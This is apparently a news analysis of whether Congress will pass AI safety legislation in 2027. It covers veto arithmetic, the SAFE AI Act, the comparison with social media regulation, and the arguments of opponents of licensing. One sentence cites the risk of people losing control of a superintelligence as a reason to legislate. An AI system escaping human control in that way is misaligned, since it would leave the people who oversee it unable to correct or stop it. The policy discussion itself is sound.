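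Sixty votes would not be enough if Trump vetoed the bill. With 56 senators and 261 House members, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to override him. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the other two new proposals have none.

Hashim gives several reasons why Trump might sign instead. Trump hates losing and might blame the advisers who told him to oppose regulation. AI companies might soften their opposition in case a Democrat becomes president, and the public is paying more attention to the risk. The accord makes Trump's signature somewhat more plausible, since he has already accepted outside auditors. But he has shown no sign of accepting a law that would bind him as well as the companies, and his informal power over releases gives him less reason to want one.

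Congress could also put AI rules into a bill the president needs, as it did in 2022 when it added the requirement to assess existential risks to the annual defence bill. That doesn't always prevent a veto. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal social media companies' legal protection for what their users post. Both chambers overrode the veto within ten days, with many Republican votes.

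Schiff's main argument for acting now is what happened with social media. "We failed on social media (and still are)," he wrote. Congress left companies to regulate themselves, and by the time it took the harms seriously, the companies were rich and their products were part of everyday life. The same could happen with AI, and if people lose control of a superintelligence, a later Congress won't be able to correct the mistake.

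The comparison is also a reason to doubt that Congress will act. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook asked for new internet rules in 2019, but an industry's public support for regulation does not mean that a law will follow. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the bill died because the House never voted on it. Parents who had lost children campaigned for that bill in person. No comparable group of victims is asking for a law on frontier models.

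In some ways AI safety should be easier to legislate than social media. The First Amendment limits what Congress can do about social media posts, whereas a rule about securing a model against theft raises fewer questions about free speech. The bills would cover a handful of developers, several of which say they want federal rules. But the worst harm from AI is still a forecast, whereas parents of teenagers could see the harms of social media.

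Opponents of a statute have better arguments than Trump's claim of a hoax. If John Cochrane is right that people make technology safer by fixing faults as they appear, a licensing system designed in early 2027 could hold back useful models to prevent something that was never going to happen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would add that it could leave the most advanced AI in the hands of a few companies. People who fear extinction also have reason to worry about haste, because a weak federal standard that overrode state laws would be hard to replace. Congress passed the oil spill bill of 1990 quickly after the *Exxon Valdez* spill partly because it had already worked on the bill for 15 years, while the SAFE AI Act is only a few days old.

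These objections apply much less to reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders check a company's safety plan. People who see AI as a normal technology accept the first two, and six companies have just agreed to hire auditors. A law limited to such measures therefore looks much more likely in 2027 than the approval system that Hashim expects. Under such a law, the government would have learned about the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody would have gained the power to stop the test beforehand.
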